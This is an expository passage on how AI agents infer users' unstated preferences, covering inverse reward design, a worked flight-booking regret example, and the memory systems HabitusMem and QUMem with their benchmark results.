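The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot whose designer had only grass and dirt paths in mind, so her reward doesn't mention lava. If the robot later meets lava and takes the reward literally, it treats the lava as harmless. Under inverse reward design, the robot recognises that she would have written the same reward whatever she thought of lava, so it remains uncertain whether lava is harmful and, if cautious, goes around it.

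The flight example shows how much depends on what the writer had in mind. Suppose the traveller could have written "cheapest" or "quickest", and *β* is 0.01 per dollar. If one instruction is worth $100 more to her than the other, she picks it about 73 per cent of the time.

If she was looking at A and B when she wrote "cheapest", the word is evidence of how she values her time. A traveller who values her time at nothing would write it 82 per cent of the time, and one who values an hour at $20 would write it 21 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, the agent should be 79 per cent sure that she doesn't mind the hours. The expected regret of booking A falls to $27, and so does the value of asking her.

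If she was thinking of her usual route, where one flight is both the cheapest and the quickest, either instruction would have served her equally well. In that case, the agent can't tell from "cheapest" how much she values her time, and the question is still worth $65.

The method protects her from D in both cases. If the search turns up D, an agent at even odds expects a regret of $360 from booking it and $90 from booking A. At 79 per cent, the expected regrets are about $149 and $67. The agent therefore passes over D, the cheapest ticket, even though she asked for the cheapest and never mentioned a limit on hours.

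This protection works only if the agent knows roughly which situations the writer had in mind and has a list of things she might care about. It can be unsure about hours because they are on the list, but it won't hesitate over a visa requirement that is missing from its model. An agent that treats every unfamiliar feature as a possible danger will also turn down good options that nobody thought to mention.

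*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from a single instruction to everything a user has said and done. It treats each statement, choice and correction as an observation of preferences that are hidden and can change. A new request can be evidence about the user, as when it mentions a new delivery address, and it also determines which preferences matter. For example, asking for something to do at the weekend doesn't make it more likely that a user enjoys gardening, but it makes that preference relevant. The system uses a language model to describe in words what the history supports, instead of calculating probabilities.

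### Preferences with a scope and a status

A stored preference can mislead an agent if the entry doesn't state when it applies. In Lu and colleagues' system, each record has four fields. The entries below are invented examples for the traveller.

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids trips over 30 hours | Said so twice and turned down a 34-hour trip | Long-haul flights | Active |
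| Wants the lowest fare | Said so once | One trip she paid for herself | Active |
| Likes aisle seats | Three early bookings | All flights | Superseded by window seats |

An agent with these records would not apply the second record to a business trip. The evidence field serves as a confidence score, since two statements and a refusal are stronger evidence than a single remark. When the user asks the system to forget a preference, its status becomes "retracted", and the record then names the topic without repeating the preference.

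These records are undated. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the conversation turns that support each preference, along with the latest one's position in the history. In the paper's example, a programmer says in one conversation that she likes concise code and that the current project must work with Python 3.9. The first remark may hold for years and the second only for that project, so QUMem stores them separately. When a request arrives, QUMem identifies what information about the user is needed, searches for it, and checks which of the findings still apply.

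On PersonaMem, a benchmark about users whose preferences change, QUMem answered 61.0 per cent of questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini, and the best of three rival memory systems answered 53.0 per cent. QUMem led by 10 points on questions about how a preference had developed, but by only 3 on questions that depended on the user's latest preference, which is usually the one an agent needs when it is about to act.

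For each request, HabitusMem uses a trained model to read the raw history together with the request and write only the relevant records, instead of keeping a finished profile. The scores below are for one of the two agents tested on a later version of the same benchmark.

| What the agent received | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Records written without seeing the request | 40.0% |
| No memory | 44.6% |
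| The best rival memory system | 48.9% |
| Records written for the request | 53.7% |
| The full history | 56.9% |

The median record was 515 tokens long, and the median full history was 31,855. When the agent had to write its own answer instead of picking one from a list, its answers scored higher for quality with the records (0.33) than with the full histories (0.23).

The labels for evidence, scope and status contributed little to the gain in accuracy. When Lu and colleagues retrained the system to write plain bullet points instead, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. Most of the gain came from knowing the request when writing the records, and records written without it were worse than no memory.

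They give a small example of why the timing matters, adapted here to the traveller. Suppose a memory has room for one yes-or-no fact, and the next request will depend either on whether she accepts overnight layovers or on whether she eats meat. All the possibilities are equally likely and independent. If the software must fill that memory before the request arrives, the agent will be wrong at least a quarter of the time. If it can wait, the agent is never wrong. This is the problem of the unknown menu again, and the remedy is to keep the raw record and summarise it as late as possible.

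The files that Salle and colleagues saved to disk also kept the raw record, but the agent had to decide to look at it. HabitusMem goes through the history again whenever the request changes, which took about 17 seconds on one graphics processor in the benchmark. That delay is minor when booking a hotel but adds up if it recurs at each of a thousand small steps.

Lu and colleagues report that the system still handles retracted preferences and exact constraints imperfectly. On the question benchmark, its input was limited to the first 32,000 characters of each history, less than a quarter of the typical length, so it could not detect preferences that changed later.

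Knowing a user's preferences also did not guarantee a good result. On a benchmark of deliveries, restaurant visits and travel bookings, the same agent succeeded in all four attempts on 12 per cent of tasks when it had a profile of the user's true preferences, and on 13 per cent when it had these records.

### Who notices that something is missing

The loss can be repaired only after a person or a program detects it. How hard it is to detect depends on where the missing information still exists.

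| What the agent lacks | How the gap could come to light | What the repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| A rule the principal stated | Software compares the summary with the original message | A few dozen tokens |
| A preference that her past choices reveal | A model rereads the history with the current decision in mind | Seconds of computing for each request |
| A preference she has but never expressed | The agent asks about it, or she sees the result and objects | The right question, or a review |
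| A preference she would form only on seeing the options | She sees the options | Some of the work she wanted to delegate |

Restoring a stated rule takes little effort because there is an original to check against. When a preference was never stated, the agent has no cue to ask about it, and the principal doesn't know that she should have mentioned it. The $65 calculation assumed that the agent had already identified her time as something that might matter, so no such calculation can start for a consideration that neither of them has in mind.

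People often recognise a bad result that they could not have ruled out in advance, so an agent can show its choice before doing anything irreversible. Like updating a proxy at intervals, this works only if the principal can observe what she left out. She can see a 70-hour journey on the itinerary, but she can't see that the agent failed to find a better price, and most people in Project Deal who had the weaker agent did not notice.

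In the flight example, a review before payment prevents much of the loss but not all of it. If half the searches turn up D, the instruction "cheapest" costs the traveller an average of $425 a trip. If the agent shows her the itinerary before it pays, she rejects D as soon as she sees the 70 hours, and the agent falls back on A, the next cheapest. Her average loss drops to $130. She accepts A because 38 hours seems bearable, and she has no reason to think she has lost anything because she has never seen B. She would have picked B and lost nothing if the agent had shown her both flights side by side, but the agent would do that only if it already suspected that she cared about the hours.
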